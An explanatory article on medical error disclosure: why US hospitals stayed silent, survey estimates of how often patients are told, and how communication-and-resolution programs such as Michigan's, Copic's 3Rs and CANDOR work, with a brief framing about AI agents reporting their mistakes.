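# Medical error disclosure programs and apology laws, and what they suggest for AI agents that make mistakes

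## What is error disclosure, and why did hospitals so often stay silent?

Error disclosure is the practice of telling a patient or their family that an error or harm occurred in medical care, and explaining what happened and what follows from it. American hospitals long endorsed disclosure in principle but often avoided it. When treatment harmed someone, they usually limited contact with the patient, admitted nothing and contested any claim, an approach now known as "deny and defend". Since the late 1980s, some hospitals have instead told the patient, apologized and, where care fell short, offered compensation. Most US states have also passed laws that keep some apologies out of court. This experience also bears on the newer problem of getting AI agents (AI systems that edit files, send messages and otherwise act on a user's behalf) to tell users plainly about their mistakes.

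A death at the veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, helps to clarify the basic terms. A man had elective oral surgery, which went well, and he went home the next day with spoken and written instructions for wound care. Within hours he had got drunk in a bar and was bleeding heavily from the surgical site, and he died in the hospital a few days later. The staff first blamed the patient's carelessness, but his medical record showed that they had known about his alcoholism and his history of ignoring medical advice. Steve Kraman, then the chief of staff, met with the clinicians, and they agreed that they could have declined to operate or kept him in the hospital for the first days of recovery. The hospital told his widow what it had found and set out to negotiate a payment that allowed for her husband's share of the responsibility. Kraman wrote up the case years later, and the disclosure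 advocate Doug Wojcieszak (2016) republished it as *A Disclosure Case from Dr. Steve Kraman*.

The death was an adverse event, meaning harm that comes from medical care rather than from the patient's illness, whether or not anyone erred. Whether it involved a medical error is harder to say. A medical error is a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan, and it may or may not hurt anyone. Nobody in Lexington had operated on the wrong site, left a sponge behind or given the wrong drug. Kraman wrote that this "wasn't really a medical error" before conceding an error of judgment, because the staff had planned for an ordinary patient when they knew he was unreliable. Negligence means care below the legal standard, and Kraman said only that a court would probably have seen the case much as the hospital did.

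A patient who reacts badly to a properly prescribed drug on first taking it has suffered an unavoidable adverse event, but if the doctor knew that the patient was sensitive to the drug, the same reaction is the result of negligence (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991, *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*). *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Leape and Brennan, 1991), which drew on the same New York hospital records, identified errors in management in 58 percent of adverse events and attributed nearly half of those to negligence. The reviewers found no error in the other four in ten or so.

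Disclosure also differs from internal reporting, in which staff notify the hospital's own safety or quality office. A hospital can report many errors internally and tell its patients nothing. A Veterans Affairs policy, *Policy Memorandum 002-2009-05*, requires both, and telling the patient does not excuse staff from filing the internal report. Federal law shields those internal records from release, and the policy forbids staff to use them as the source of what they tell the patient, so the hospital has to use other sources, such as the medical chart. Some people who work on disclosure programs dislike the word "disclosure". Benjamin, Peterson and colleagues (2025) argue in *The power and pain of words* that it implies someone has been hiding information and may go on doing so. Historically, American hospitals often did hide information about errors from patients.

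### How a malpractice claim works

A claim is any demand for compensation, and it becomes a lawsuit only when the patient files it in court. To win, the patient has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard the profession expects and that this failure caused an injury that did real damage, so a bad outcome or a harmless mistake is not enough. Proof usually depends on records that the hospital wrote and keeps, and on other doctors, who testify for each side about what a competent colleague would have done.

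A liability insurer, funded by premiums, usually pays the patient on the doctor's behalf, and many hospitals insure themselves and their staff. In Utah in the early 1990s, three insurers wrote about 80 percent of malpractice policies, and two of them were hospital organizations. The insurer typically investigates the claim, hires the defense lawyers, and decides whether to settle or fight. Its policy commonly requires the doctor to cooperate and to admit nothing without the insurer's consent. Insurers sometimes open a file based on an internal incident report, before any patient has asked for anything. The hospital's own lawyers and risk managers (the staff who handle its exposure to claims) advise on what clinicians may say and which documents stay confidential.

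The patient's lawyer usually works for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the patient recovers. This lets people sue who could never pay by the hour, but the lawyer has to expect an award large enough to cover the cost of the case. Lost earnings make up much of a typical award, so a retired or poor patient with a sound claim may find no lawyer to take it. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) gives this as a likely reason why the elderly and the poor were especially prominent among the negligently injured patients who made no claim.

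### Why silence looked prudent

This system made it easy to advise hospitals to say nothing. Patients file a claim only if they suspect that medical care caused their injury, and many can't tell an error from a complication or the course of the disease. If the hospital stayed silent, the deadline to sue could also pass. Utah and Colorado both gave patients two years, although in many states that period starts only once the patient could reasonably have discovered the injury.

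Speaking, by contrast, could supply the evidence. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, recounts cases in which the result turned on a single word. One court took a physician's remark that he blamed himself for a patient's return to the hospital as compassion, or at most remorse. Where doctors had called their own mistake "careless" or "negligent", courts let the jury hear it. In *Woronka v. Sewall*, a case from 1946, the doctor had told a patient after a difficult delivery that her injury came from negligence "when they were upstairs". No doctor at a bedside could be sure on which side of the line a sentence would fall, so attorneys urged their clients to avoid such statements altogether. (The apology laws that states later passed were an attempt to remove this risk.)

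In its full form, deny and defend forbade clinicians to talk things through, and perhaps reconcile, with the patients they had harmed, according to *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues, 2025). A doctor who explained anyway would have defied the people paying for the defense. Doctors also had their own reasons to comply. Insurance does not cover the lost practice time, damage to reputation and psychological stress that Studdert and colleagues list as effects of a claim. Many clinicians also worry about higher premiums and about an entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions that hospitals consult when they appoint doctors.

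### How few negligent injuries lead to a claim

The best-known evidence on what hospitals gained by staying silent comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which drew a random sample of 31,429 records of patients discharged from 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened each record, and two physicians independently reviewed every flagged one to judge whether care had caused an injury and whether that care had been negligent. Brennan and colleagues estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7 percent of hospitalizations and that negligence caused 27.6 percent of those events. Statewide, they estimated 27,179 negligent injuries that year, including 6,895 deaths.

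*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) then matched the same patients against statewide records of malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients in the sample with negligent injuries, eight had filed claims. Weighting the sample to represent the state gave an estimated claim rate of 1.53 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 percent. Even at the top of that range, about 30 patients suffered negligent injuries for each one who filed a claim.

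The same paper reports 7.6 negligent injuries statewide for every malpractice claim. Most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers had not judged to be negligent injuries, and there was very little overlap between the people who were negligently injured and the people who claimed. The share of negligently injured patients who made a claim was therefore smaller than the one in eight that the ratio might suggest.

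These figures rest on doctors' reading of old charts, and the doctors did not agree well about negligence. When a second team re-reviewed records at two hospitals, its judgments on negligence matched the first team's 93 percent of the time, but negligence was rare, and reviewers who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. The kappa statistic, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24 for negligence and 0.61 for whether an adverse event had occurred. Some patients on the list of 280 therefore probably did not belong there, and others were missing from it. A later follow-up was somewhat reassuring, since according to Studdert and colleagues, the reviewers' judgments of negligence agreed closely with those of insurers' experts in all but 3 of 46 litigated cases.

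New York in the 1980s was also unusually litigious, so Studdert and colleagues repeated the exercise in Utah and Colorado, using 14,700 records from 1992, and got nearly the same result. They found 161 negligent injuries, 97 percent of which led to no claim. Weighted to the two states, the chance of a claim after a negligent injury was 2.5 percent, rising only to 3.8 percent when the injury caused significant or major disability. Of the 18 claims they could match to a patient in the sample, 14 involved no negligence that the reviewers could see, and 10 involved no adverse event. Eighteen is a small number, but the pattern matches what Localio and colleagues had found.

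A hospital's lawyer could fear that disclosure would bring many more claims. If fewer than 2 in 100 negligently injured patients claim when nobody tells them anything, and disclosure led just another 10 in 100 to claim, claims from this group would rise to more than six times their previous number. This illustration assumes that many informed patients would sue. It also ignores the many claims from patients who suffered no negligence, some of whom might have dropped the matter after a frank explanation. Still, the fear was reasonable, because no hospital had yet tried disclosure and measured the results.

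### Motives other than money

Fear of litigation explains only part of the silence. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) also point to fear of damage to reputation and fear of facing an upset patient or family. They see an ordinary human habit beneath all three fears. People who have been part of something that went wrong minimize it, rationalize it and hope it will blow over. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues describe a "culture of silence and shame" around harm. A doctor who has hurt someone while trying to help has to tell that person face to face, often before anyone knows exactly what happened.

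It may not even be clear who should speak. Benjamin and Gallagher note that most harm arises when a team of professionals runs into system failures, and seldom from one person's act. Each team member can sincerely believe that someone else should give the explanation. Some organizations also fear that a count of the patients they have harmed would hurt their reputation and attract plaintiffs' attorneys. Removing the legal risk would leave most of these motives in place.

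### From Lexington to CANDOR

The Lexington hospital broke with the usual practice in 1987. *Empathic disclosure of adverse events to patients* (2014) recounts that the hospital's chief of staff and a government staff attorney discovered that a mistake in care had caused a recent death, and decided to tell the family, who knew nothing about the mistake. The hospital then made it a rule to disclose every injury caused by error, large or small, and negotiate compensation. Few outsiders probably knew much about the policy until Kraman and Hamm (1999), in *Risk management*, described it and its effect on liability payments in a medical journal.

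Also in 1999, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body in Washington, released *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that preventable medical errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year. According to the law professor Gabriel Teninbaum, a critic of the programs that followed, hospital apology programs barely existed before the report.

In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including "unanticipated outcomes". That year the University of Michigan Health System started the program now known as the Michigan Model, in which the hospital investigates harm and offers compensation on its own initiative when an error or system failure caused the harm. Such programs later became known as communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs). In 2016 the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality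 published a toolkit for setting them up, called CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution).

### The duty to tell

In *Handling hospital errors*, an editorial published alongside Kraman and Hamm's article, Wu (1999) asked in the subtitle whether disclosure is "the best defense". Much of the later debate has also been about what protects the hospital. The Lexington team's account in the *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards* puts ethics first, calling full disclosure "the moral and ethical thing to do" before discussing the financial results.

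The moral argument for disclosure is that patients injured by their care need a true account of what happened to make good decisions about corrective treatment, whether to stay with the same doctor, and perhaps work and money. They depend on the doctor for that account because they may have been unconscious, lacked medical training, or not been in the room. Staying silent uses that dependence against the patients it was meant to serve. This argument applies whether disclosure raises or lowers the hospital's costs.

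If patients who learn of negligence make more claims, part of the added cost is money they were already owed but had gone without because nobody told them. When hospitals stayed silent, they and their insurers avoided this expense, and the injured patients bore it instead. In Colorado, the negligently injured patients who made no claim were on average 19 years older than those who did, and poorer.

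Some objections to disclosure are fair. The news may distress a dying patient who can do nothing with it, and an error that affected nobody may not be worth discussing. Early explanations can turn out to be wrong. Doctors who gave good care can still lose time, sleep and reputation to a malpractice claim. The first three objections bear on when to speak and how much to say, but they do little to justify concealing a serious injury. The last is a legitimate complaint about how the liability system treats doctors, but the injured patient is not responsible for that system.

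## How often are patients told about errors?

American hospitals seem to tell patients about three or four in ten of the errors and injuries that researchers can identify. Nobody keeps a national count, so researchers have estimated the rate by asking patients whether anyone told them, by asking clinicians what they do, and by checking what followed known harmful events. Each method misses something, and some of the gaps raise the estimate while others lower it. Patients' wishes are much clearer. In *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*, 98.8 percent of the members who returned a questionnaire wanted their doctors to tell them about errors.

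### What patients report

The Kaiser Family Foundation/Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical Errors* (2002) surveyed a national sample of 1,207 adults by telephone. Interviewers defined medical errors as mistakes in care that result in serious harm, some of them preventable, and asked whether people had ever been personally involved in a preventable error in their own care or a family member's. Forty-two percent said yes. Interviewers then asked those 528 people whether the doctor or other health professionals involved in the most recent error had told them "that a medical error had been made". Thirty percent said yes and 68 percent said no.

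People without medical training may call something an error when no doctor would agree, and that would make hospitals look more secretive than they are. The companion survey gives some reason to doubt that this explains the result. It put the same question to 831 practicing physicians about their own and their families' care. About a third of them had been involved in a preventable error, and 31 percent of that group said that someone had told them. Doctors can recognize an error better than most patients can, and they came up with almost the same figure. (They can also spot more of the errors that nobody mentions, which would lower their rate.)

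Fifteen years later the figure had barely changed. *Americans’ Experiences with Medical Errors and Views on Patient Safety* (NORC and IHI/NPSF, 2017) reports a survey of 2,536 adults from a national panel, conducted online and by telephone, that again defined the term first. Twenty-one percent had experienced an error in their own care, and 31 percent had been closely involved in the care of someone else who had. Forty-one percent had one or both experiences. Staff at the facility had told the patient about the error in one-third of these cases.

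Hospitals may still have made progress between the two surveys, since most of the errors that people described in 2017 happened outside hospitals, where a hospital's disclosure policy may not apply. The most common complaint, from 59 percent of those with experience of an error, was a missed, wrong or late diagnosis. Unlike a surgeon who leaves a sponge behind, a family doctor who missed a tumor may never learn that there is something to disclose if the patient goes elsewhere.

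Some surveys also cover whether patients tell staff about errors, which is easy to confuse with whether staff tell patients. In the 2017 survey, nearly half of the people who perceived an error had told staff about it. The Harvard School of Public Health (2014) asked Massachusetts residents who had experienced an error whether they had reported it to anyone. The Betsy Lehman Center, the state's patient safety agency, followed in 2019 with a study of how open communication affects patients after harm. Both Massachusetts studies are better evidence of what patients do and feel after an error than of how often staff disclose one.

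All patient surveys miss the errors that patients never learned about, and the more errors patients miss, the higher the calculated disclosure rate. Suppose staff disclose 20 of every 100 errors and patients discover half of the other 80 themselves. Researchers who survey those patients will hear about 60 errors, 20 of them disclosed by staff, and will calculate a disclosure rate of 33 percent when the true rate is 20 percent.

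Some biases work the other way. Patients forget conversations, especially ones they had while sick or sedated, and they count events that a doctor would classify differently. In the 2017 survey, four in ten of those with experience of an error said that staff had not treated the patient with respect, a fair complaint but one that few doctors would think to disclose as an error. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a survey of 2,582 hospital patients in which 29 percent reported "negative effects" of their care. Physicians who reviewed these reports classified 71 percent of them as adverse events. Patients therefore identify harm reasonably well, but a rate based on their reports includes a fair number of events that their doctors would dispute.

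### Starting from known events

A better approach is to list harmful events without asking the patients, and then check what the patients were told. The newest figures come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, whose office had earlier identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. In 2023 the office asked the hospitals what they had done about these events, and 154 hospitals returned surveys covering 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The office published the disclosure result in 2025. Hospitals had told patients about roughly one-third of the harm events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

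This one-third figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because the hospitals were describing their own conduct about five years later. TechTarget also leaves unclear which events the fraction covers. If it covers all 266, patients were told about roughly 89. If it covers only the 94 events that the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems detected, patients were told about roughly 31, or 12 percent of all 266. The list also consists of harms, many of which may not have involved an error.

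The same investigation found that hospitals can stay silent without meaning to conceal anything, because staff do not recognize an event as harm. The inspector general's report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. They saw them as known complications or side effects, part of the normal course of care. A doctor might still mention such an event to the patient, but a hospital that does not regard it as harm is unlikely to sit down with the family to explain it.

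Researchers often cite *Disclosure of hospital adverse events and its association with patients' ratings* (Lopez, Weissman and Schneider, 2009) for the disclosure rate of known events, though its list of events also came from patients. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of adults who had stayed in Massachusetts hospitals between April and October 2003. HCPLive's *Discussing adverse events with patients* gives the number of hospitals as 16. In the interviews, 603 patients reported 845 adverse events, and physicians then reviewed the reports to judge which events were preventable. Staff had disclosed 40 percent of the events. An early analysis of the same interviews put the disclosure rate for preventable events at 28 percent.

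Those figures are low given how broadly the team defined disclosure. An event counted as disclosed if hospital staff had told the patient about it or if the hospital had made a special effort to help the patient cope with its effects. The physician review removes much of the concern that patients mislabeled what happened to them, but it doesn't account for events they never noticed.

A list of errors drawn from hospitals' internal incident reports would be badly skewed. *Patient safety in primary care* cites research in which voluntary reporting missed 90 percent of adverse events. Staff who file a report have already shown some willingness to acknowledge the event, so patients are probably told about reported events more often than about unreported ones.

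### What clinicians say they do

Surveys of clinicians could capture errors that patients never discover, but they depend on doctors' memory and candor. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,891 American physicians for *Survey Shows That at Least Some Physicians Are Not Always Open or Honest with Patients*. About a third did not completely agree that doctors should disclose serious medical errors to patients. Roughly one in five said that within the past year they had not fully disclosed a mistake to a patient because they feared a lawsuit.

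That second number is a share of doctors and can't be converted into a share of errors. Some of the other four in five may have made no mistake that year. Others may have kept quiet about one for a different reason, such as shame, and could truthfully answer no.

Reported disclosure rates depend heavily on the question. *The aftermath of adverse events in Spanish primary care* reports that 64 percent of hospital doctors and almost half of primary care doctors said they had informed a patient of an adverse event. Only about a third of the doctors and nurses surveyed thought that patients in their own center were told about adverse events. The first two figures would count a doctor who had told a patient even once in a long career. The third reflects how staff see ordinary practice, and it is close to what American patients report.

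Studies that compare what doctors believe about disclosure with what they have done tend to find a wide gap, but they often exaggerate it. D'Errico, Pennelli and colleagues (2015), in *The right to be informed and fear of disclosure*, surveyed 48 physicians at an Italian cancer center. All of them agreed that patients should be told about mistakes, since they would want the same for themselves. Half had never disclosed an error to a patient, and another 22 percent had done so only because the patient asked what had happened. However, 54 percent also said they had made no mistakes in the past year. If they believed that, they weren't hiding errors from that year, even if they were wrong.

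D'Errico and colleagues also cite an American survey in which 97 percent of doctors favored disclosing an error that caused minor harm and 93 percent favored disclosing one that caused serious harm. Only 41 percent had actually disclosed an error that caused minor harm, and only 5 percent one that caused serious harm, though most had presumably never caused serious harm. Seventeen doctors had told a patient or family about a mistake that caused disability or death, and 15 had at some time made such a mistake and said nothing. Nearly every doctor expected to disclose a serious error, but among the few who had faced the choice, silence was almost as common as disclosure.

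### Telling part of the story

Many disclosures are only partial. Suppose a doctor's badly written order leads to a patient getting ten times the intended dose of insulin. The doctor might truthfully say that the patient's blood sugar fell too low and that the team treated it. The patient would then know about the adverse event, but not that anyone had made a mistake.

Gallagher and colleagues (2006), in *Choosing your words carefully*, studied how doctors would talk to patients about errors. They mailed a survey to physicians in Missouri, Washington State and Canada, and 2,637 took part. Each received one of four scenarios involving a serious error. The scenarios differed by specialty, medical or surgical, and by how obvious the error would be to a patient who wasn't told. The doctors then chose what they would tell the patient from a set of scripted statements.

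Only 42 percent would have said explicitly that an error had occurred, and 56 percent would have mentioned the adverse event but not the error. About a third would have apologized explicitly for the error, and most of the others would have expressed general regret. Nineteen percent would not have volunteered anything about the cause, and 63 percent would have given no specifics on how the hospital would prevent a repeat.

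In the scenarios, 51 percent of doctors would have named the error when the patient was likely to notice it, compared with 32 percent when the patient was unlikely to. Each doctor saw only one scenario, so none could compare the two and adjust an answer to seem consistent. The gap between specialties was larger, with 58 percent of doctors in medical specialties who would have named the error, compared with 19 percent of surgeons. The two groups read different scenarios, though, which may explain part of the gap.

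Doctors made these choices on paper, without facing an angry relative or having to call an insurer first, so they may well be less forthcoming in real conversations. They also had to choose among prewritten sentences, and some might have found better words themselves.

Partial disclosure helps explain why doctors and patients give such different accounts. The doctor in the insulin example could sincerely report having disclosed the event, while the patient could sincerely report that nobody had mentioned an error. In the 2002 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation/Harvard School of Public Health, slightly more people had received an apology (33 percent) than had been told that an error had been made (30 percent), so at least a few got an apology from someone who never told them about the error. Even among people who reported an error themselves, only about half said in the 2017 survey by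 NORC and IHI/NPSF that a health care provider or staff member then spoke openly and directly about it.

### What predicts silence

The results on visible and hidden errors come from hypothetical cases, but the Massachusetts interviews suggest a similar pattern in real ones. Lopez and colleagues found that the odds of disclosure for preventable events were 0.58 times those for unpreventable events, holding other features constant. If an unpreventable event had a 50 percent chance of being disclosed, an otherwise similar preventable one would have about a 37 percent chance. Hospitals were thus less open about the events they could have avoided, which are also the ones that might support a malpractice claim.

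Severity has a less consistent effect. In the same study, events that required additional treatment were more likely to be disclosed (odds ratio 1.64), which makes sense because a doctor can hardly order a second operation without giving a reason. But disclosure was less likely (odds ratio 0.49) when the patient still had effects from the event at the time of the interview. Staff may have avoided patients with lasting injuries, or patients who hadn't recovered may have remembered the conversations differently or felt that what they heard fell short of an explanation. Interviews after the fact can't separate these possibilities.

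Doctors often name fear of a lawsuit as an obstacle to disclosure. D'Errico and colleagues report that 31 percent of their Italian physicians named it and 33 percent named fear of losing the patient's trust, though the head counts printed beside those percentages, 15 and 6, evidently come from groups of different sizes. Finkelstein, Brezis and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure following a medical error*, describe how the fear of lawsuits spreads through an institution. They observed 15 workshops in Israel where 997 participants, mostly nurses and doctors, discussed disclosure with patients who had been harmed by errors at other hospitals. Hospital directors and risk managers praised transparency, then warned staff that a family might take an apology as an admission of guilt. One participant said that until the legal position changed, "these words about transparency are nice, but they are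 empty". The participants had volunteered to attend, so they were probably more sympathetic to disclosure than their colleagues.

Many clinicians also say that they don't know how to hold the conversation. In the Spanish study, about 90 percent of staff wanted training in how to tell patients about adverse events. A participant in one of the Israeli workshops put it as "We do not have the training to say we are sorry". This shows a demand for training, but not that more training would lead to more disclosure. More than a third of the Spanish staff also thought that a patient might react very badly, and a course may do little about that fear. (How patients do react is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

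Doctors are also likely to stay silent about errors that someone else made. Just over half of the Italian physicians thought that the doctor who made the mistake should inform the patient. This rule is reasonable when that doctor knows about the mistake and is willing to speak, but it gives no guidance to a specialist who finds another hospital's mistake on an old scan and may know little about how it happened.

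The 2002 surveys also included a case in which a surgeon overlooked a drug allergy in the patient's record and ordered the drug, and a nurse then gave it. Among the public, 97 percent of those who held the surgeon responsible said the surgeon should be required to report the error to the patient or family, while 74 percent of those who held the nurse responsible said the same of the nurse. Physicians also expected more of the surgeon.

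### What the numbers support

The best available estimate of the disclosure rate is 30 to 40 percent for harm that patients know about. Two national surveys 15 years apart and the Massachusetts interviews all found rates in that range, despite using different definitions. The inspector general's figure of one-third is consistent with these results, if it covers every event on the list. For preventable harm, the rate is probably at or below the bottom of the range. It must be lower still for errors that patients never notice, since any patient who is told about an error then knows about it. Presumably even fewer patients are told that an error occurred, why it occurred and what the hospital will do about it, given how few doctors chose to say all of that even on paper.

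The surveys don't support a single rate because they counted different things. Some counted every perceived error, some only preventable errors, and some all adverse events. Their definitions of disclosure ranged from an explicit admission to a special effort to help. A hospital could raise its rate by defining harm more narrowly, without telling any more patients. Most of the figures also describe ordinary care, so they can't show how often patients are told about errors at hospitals that run a disclosure program or under laws that require disclosure.

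Researchers would get a more reliable figure by finding the events in medical records and then, soon afterwards, asking both the patient and the hospital what they remember of the conversation. The inspector general's office had the records but asked only the hospitals, and Lopez and colleagues asked only the patients.

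## How does a communication-and-resolution program work?

A communication-and-resolution program (CRP) assigns specific people to respond when care harms a patient and sets deadlines for them. Without such a program, a doctor who isn't sure who should speak or what to say can put off talking to the patient indefinitely.

### The Michigan Model's principles

The University of Michigan Health System promises to "apologize and learn when we're wrong", to explain and defend its care when it was right, and to treat court as a last resort. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) sets out similar commitments for communication-and-resolution programs in general. (Richard Boothman ran the Michigan program as the health system's chief risk officer.) When unreasonable care injures a patient, the hospital apologizes and compensates the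 patient quickly and fairly. When a patient does badly despite reasonable care, the hospital still gives an honest explanation, but it pays nothing and defends its staff if the patient sues. In both cases, it looks for changes that would protect future patients.

Michigan first has clinicians from the relevant field review whether the care was reasonable. A defense lawyer can sometimes win even when the care was poor, because the records are thin or an expert witness is persuasive, so Michigan may end up apologizing in a case that it could have won. It also fights some cases, and between August 2001 and September 2002 it took seven to trial and won six.

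Michigan had some advantages that other hospitals lack. State law requires patients to give notice six months before they sue for malpractice, and the hospital uses that time to investigate and talk to them. The health system also insures itself and its doctors, so a single office manages every claim. Elsewhere, a surgeon and a hospital may have different insurers, and both have to agree before anyone can make an offer. *Best Practices for Patient Representation in the CARE Program and Other CRPs* (Canel, Devoe and Shah, 2014) reports that some insurance risk managers doubted that private insurers would give up cases they might be able to defend.

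### A sponge left behind

Hickson and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old man has urgent surgery to remove part of his colon, and three days later a routine CT scan shows a surgical sponge in his abdomen. They describe the first hours of the response only briefly. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) covers those hours in more detail in its CRP toolkit, CANDOR, particularly in the *CANDOR Event Checklist* and the *Implementation Guide for the CANDOR Process*.

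A staff member reports the sponge through the hospital's safety reporting system, and the hospital's leaders are told. Ideally, the hospital starts assembling its response team within 30 minutes, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The team makes sure the patient is stable, looks after him and his family, and offers support to the clinicians involved.

AHRQ wants someone to talk to the patient within 60 minutes of the event. Nobody knew about the sponge for three days, so the hour could only start when it was found. The treating doctor, or a colleague trained in disclosure, can tell the patient that the scan shows a sponge and that it has to come out. They can say they are sorry this happened to him, that the hospital doesn't yet know how it happened, and that someone will tell him what it finds. They shouldn't guess at the cause or blame a colleague. Doug Wojcieszak, the disclosure advocate,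 told Canel and colleagues that this first conversation is like grief counseling and should leave out the law and the standard of care.

The investigation starts at the same time. Staff secure the equipment and records, which here would include the sponge counts, the operating room schedule and the log of pages to the surgeon. They note any additions or changes to the patient's chart. The hospital puts its own bills and the doctors' fees on hold, so the patient isn't billed for having the sponge removed. It also notifies its lawyers and any insurer that might be involved, and picks a liaison for the family.

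The safety and risk staff then interview the operating room team. The team knew the rule on counting sponges, but the operation was a late addition to the schedule, everyone was busy, and someone recorded a wrong count as correct. AHRQ allows 30 to 45 days for this kind of investigation. Clinicians from the same field may review the care, and in the typical CRP that Schulz (2025) outlines in *Resolution After Medical Injuries*, an outside expert also reviews it. Leaders and the clinicians involved meet to agree on the findings, and the hospital goes over them with its malpractice insurer. In the sponge case, the leaders conclude that the harm was avoidable.

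The chief of staff, the head of surgical nursing and the risk manager go to the patient's bedside. The surgeon was supposed to join them but reports an emergency just beforehand. The three explain the findings, apologize, and tell the patient that the harm deserves compensation. They also say the hospital will review its counting policy, have staff call out the result after the second count, retrain the nurses, and audit counts on every shift for six months.

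The patient thanks the leaders and asks what they plan to do about the incompetent nurses. The surgeon had visited him that morning and blamed "rookie nurses" for the mistake. The leaders reopen the investigation and find that the nurse and the surgical technician each had more than five years' experience and strong evaluations. The surgeon had interrupted their counts, made the nurse hold a phone to his ear while he closed the wound, and refused her request to count again. Retraining the nurses would have done little to change the surgeon's behavior.

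The hospital orders a review of the surgeon's conduct and health. Its leaders return to the patient several times to repeat the apology and correct what the surgeon told him about the nurses. They assign one person to arrange his further care and discuss payment. The hospital works out the financial and emotional harm from the mistake, including future harm, and he accepts its offer. He never consults a lawyer, though the leaders had assured him that they would treat him no differently if he did.

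Programs differ on whether to recommend that patients hire a lawyer. Staff at the veterans' hospital in Lexington told patients to hire one in the same conversation in which they said compensation was due. Michigan offers to meet with patients and their lawyers together. AHRQ's checklist includes notifying the hospital's own counsel, but not advising the patient to find a lawyer.

### The same patient after reasonable care

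Suppose the scan had instead shown a leak where the surgeon had rejoined the bowel, which is what it was meant to check for. Staff would still report the leak, talk to the patient within the hour, hold the bills and investigate, because CANDOR applies to any unexpected harm, even when nobody yet knows the cause. But this time the reviewers would find that the surgeon joined the bowel properly and that the team caught the leak promptly.

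Hospital staff then meet with the patient, often joined by one of the clinicians who treated him. They explain what a leak is, why one can follow a well-performed operation, and how the reviewers reached their conclusion. They can say they are sorry he is going through this, but they don't apologize for an error or offer payment, because the reviewers found no error. The hospital also has to decide whether to keep holding the bills. If it releases them, the patient may have to pay his share of the cost of treating the leak.

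In UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026), the physician and bioethicist Thomas Gallagher says that patients who suffer unavoidable harm still want to know what happened and why. Michigan reports that many patients are satisfied with a full explanation, and that those who get none often conclude that their care was poor. A patient who disagrees with the finding can still sue, and the hospital will defend the case.

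Refusing to pay when care was reasonable protects doctors who gave good care, since the hospital won't settle a weak claim just to be rid of it. It also makes the finding on reasonableness very important, because of two patients with the same injuries and lost wages, one can receive a full settlement and the other nothing.

### Copic's 3Rs: limited reimbursement

Copic, a Colorado malpractice insurer, divides up cases differently from the Michigan Model. It launched its 3Rs program (Recognize, Respond and Resolve) in 2000 and says it has since assisted more than 9,500 patients. One was a 47-year-old man who developed a leak after an uneventful operation for rectal cancer and needed a second operation. Copic reimbursed his out-of-pocket costs for the extra care and travel, and took account of his longer recovery. Nothing in Copic's account suggests that anyone made a mistake. Under the Michigan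 Model, a patient like him would get an explanation but no payment.

According to Copic's *3Rs Program*, the doctor has to start the process by calling Copic after a bad outcome. Copic's staff then decide whether the case qualifies and coach the doctor on what to say. Copic won't consider a case at a patient's request, and it tells doctors not to mention the program until it gives the go-ahead. The program is voluntary for the insurer, the doctor and the patient. Copic's public description mentions exclusions but doesn't list them.

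A written claim is one of the things that disqualify a patient. Without one, the doctor can also avoid being reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal register of malpractice payments, as the title of *No written claim strategy can help avoid harmful reports about doctors* suggests. The paper puts the maximum payment at $30,000 for out-of-pocket expenses and lost time. In return, patients agree not to pursue legal action, although they keep the right to sue. Copic's current description gives no maximum, so the figure may have changed. However, ASHRM, a society for hospital risk managers, also gives $30,000 as an example of a typical limit for such programs.

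Programs like Michigan's, which researchers call "early settlement", have no such low limit, but the patient has to give up more. The hospital makes its offer in exchange for a written waiver of liability, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The review covers *Communication-and-resolution programs* (2014), a study of six early programs of both types.

A patient with $8,000 in bills after a complication that was nobody's fault would do better under the 3Rs program, but a patient left unable to work by a clear error would do far better with a fair settlement, since $30,000 might not replace a year's wages. Copic says that fewer than 5 percent of the patients it pays later take legal action. It's unclear how much the payments contribute to that low rate, because Copic chooses which cases to accept and may well leave out those most likely to end in court.

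### What CANDOR added

Michigan built its program around its own staff and insurance. AHRQ's toolkit, based partly on Michigan's experience, turned the approach into written procedures for other hospitals after tests at 14 hospitals in three health systems. The toolkit divides the process into five components: identifying an event, activating the response, responding and disclosing, investigating, and resolving the case. It also has eight training modules, with videos of good and bad disclosure conversations. AHRQ tells hospitals to expect implementation to take at least 12 to 18 months.

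Under CANDOR, any unexpected physical, emotional or financial harm to a patient should start the process. A hospital that waited for a complaint would miss patients who didn't know that anything had gone wrong, and one that waited for proof of error might wait for weeks. Staff still have to recognize the harm, and the inspector general's investigation of Medicare patients found that hospital staff often dismissed harm as a known complication. Gallagher says that most hospitals don't know which events belong in a CRP, and the center he co-founded has published a definition to help them.

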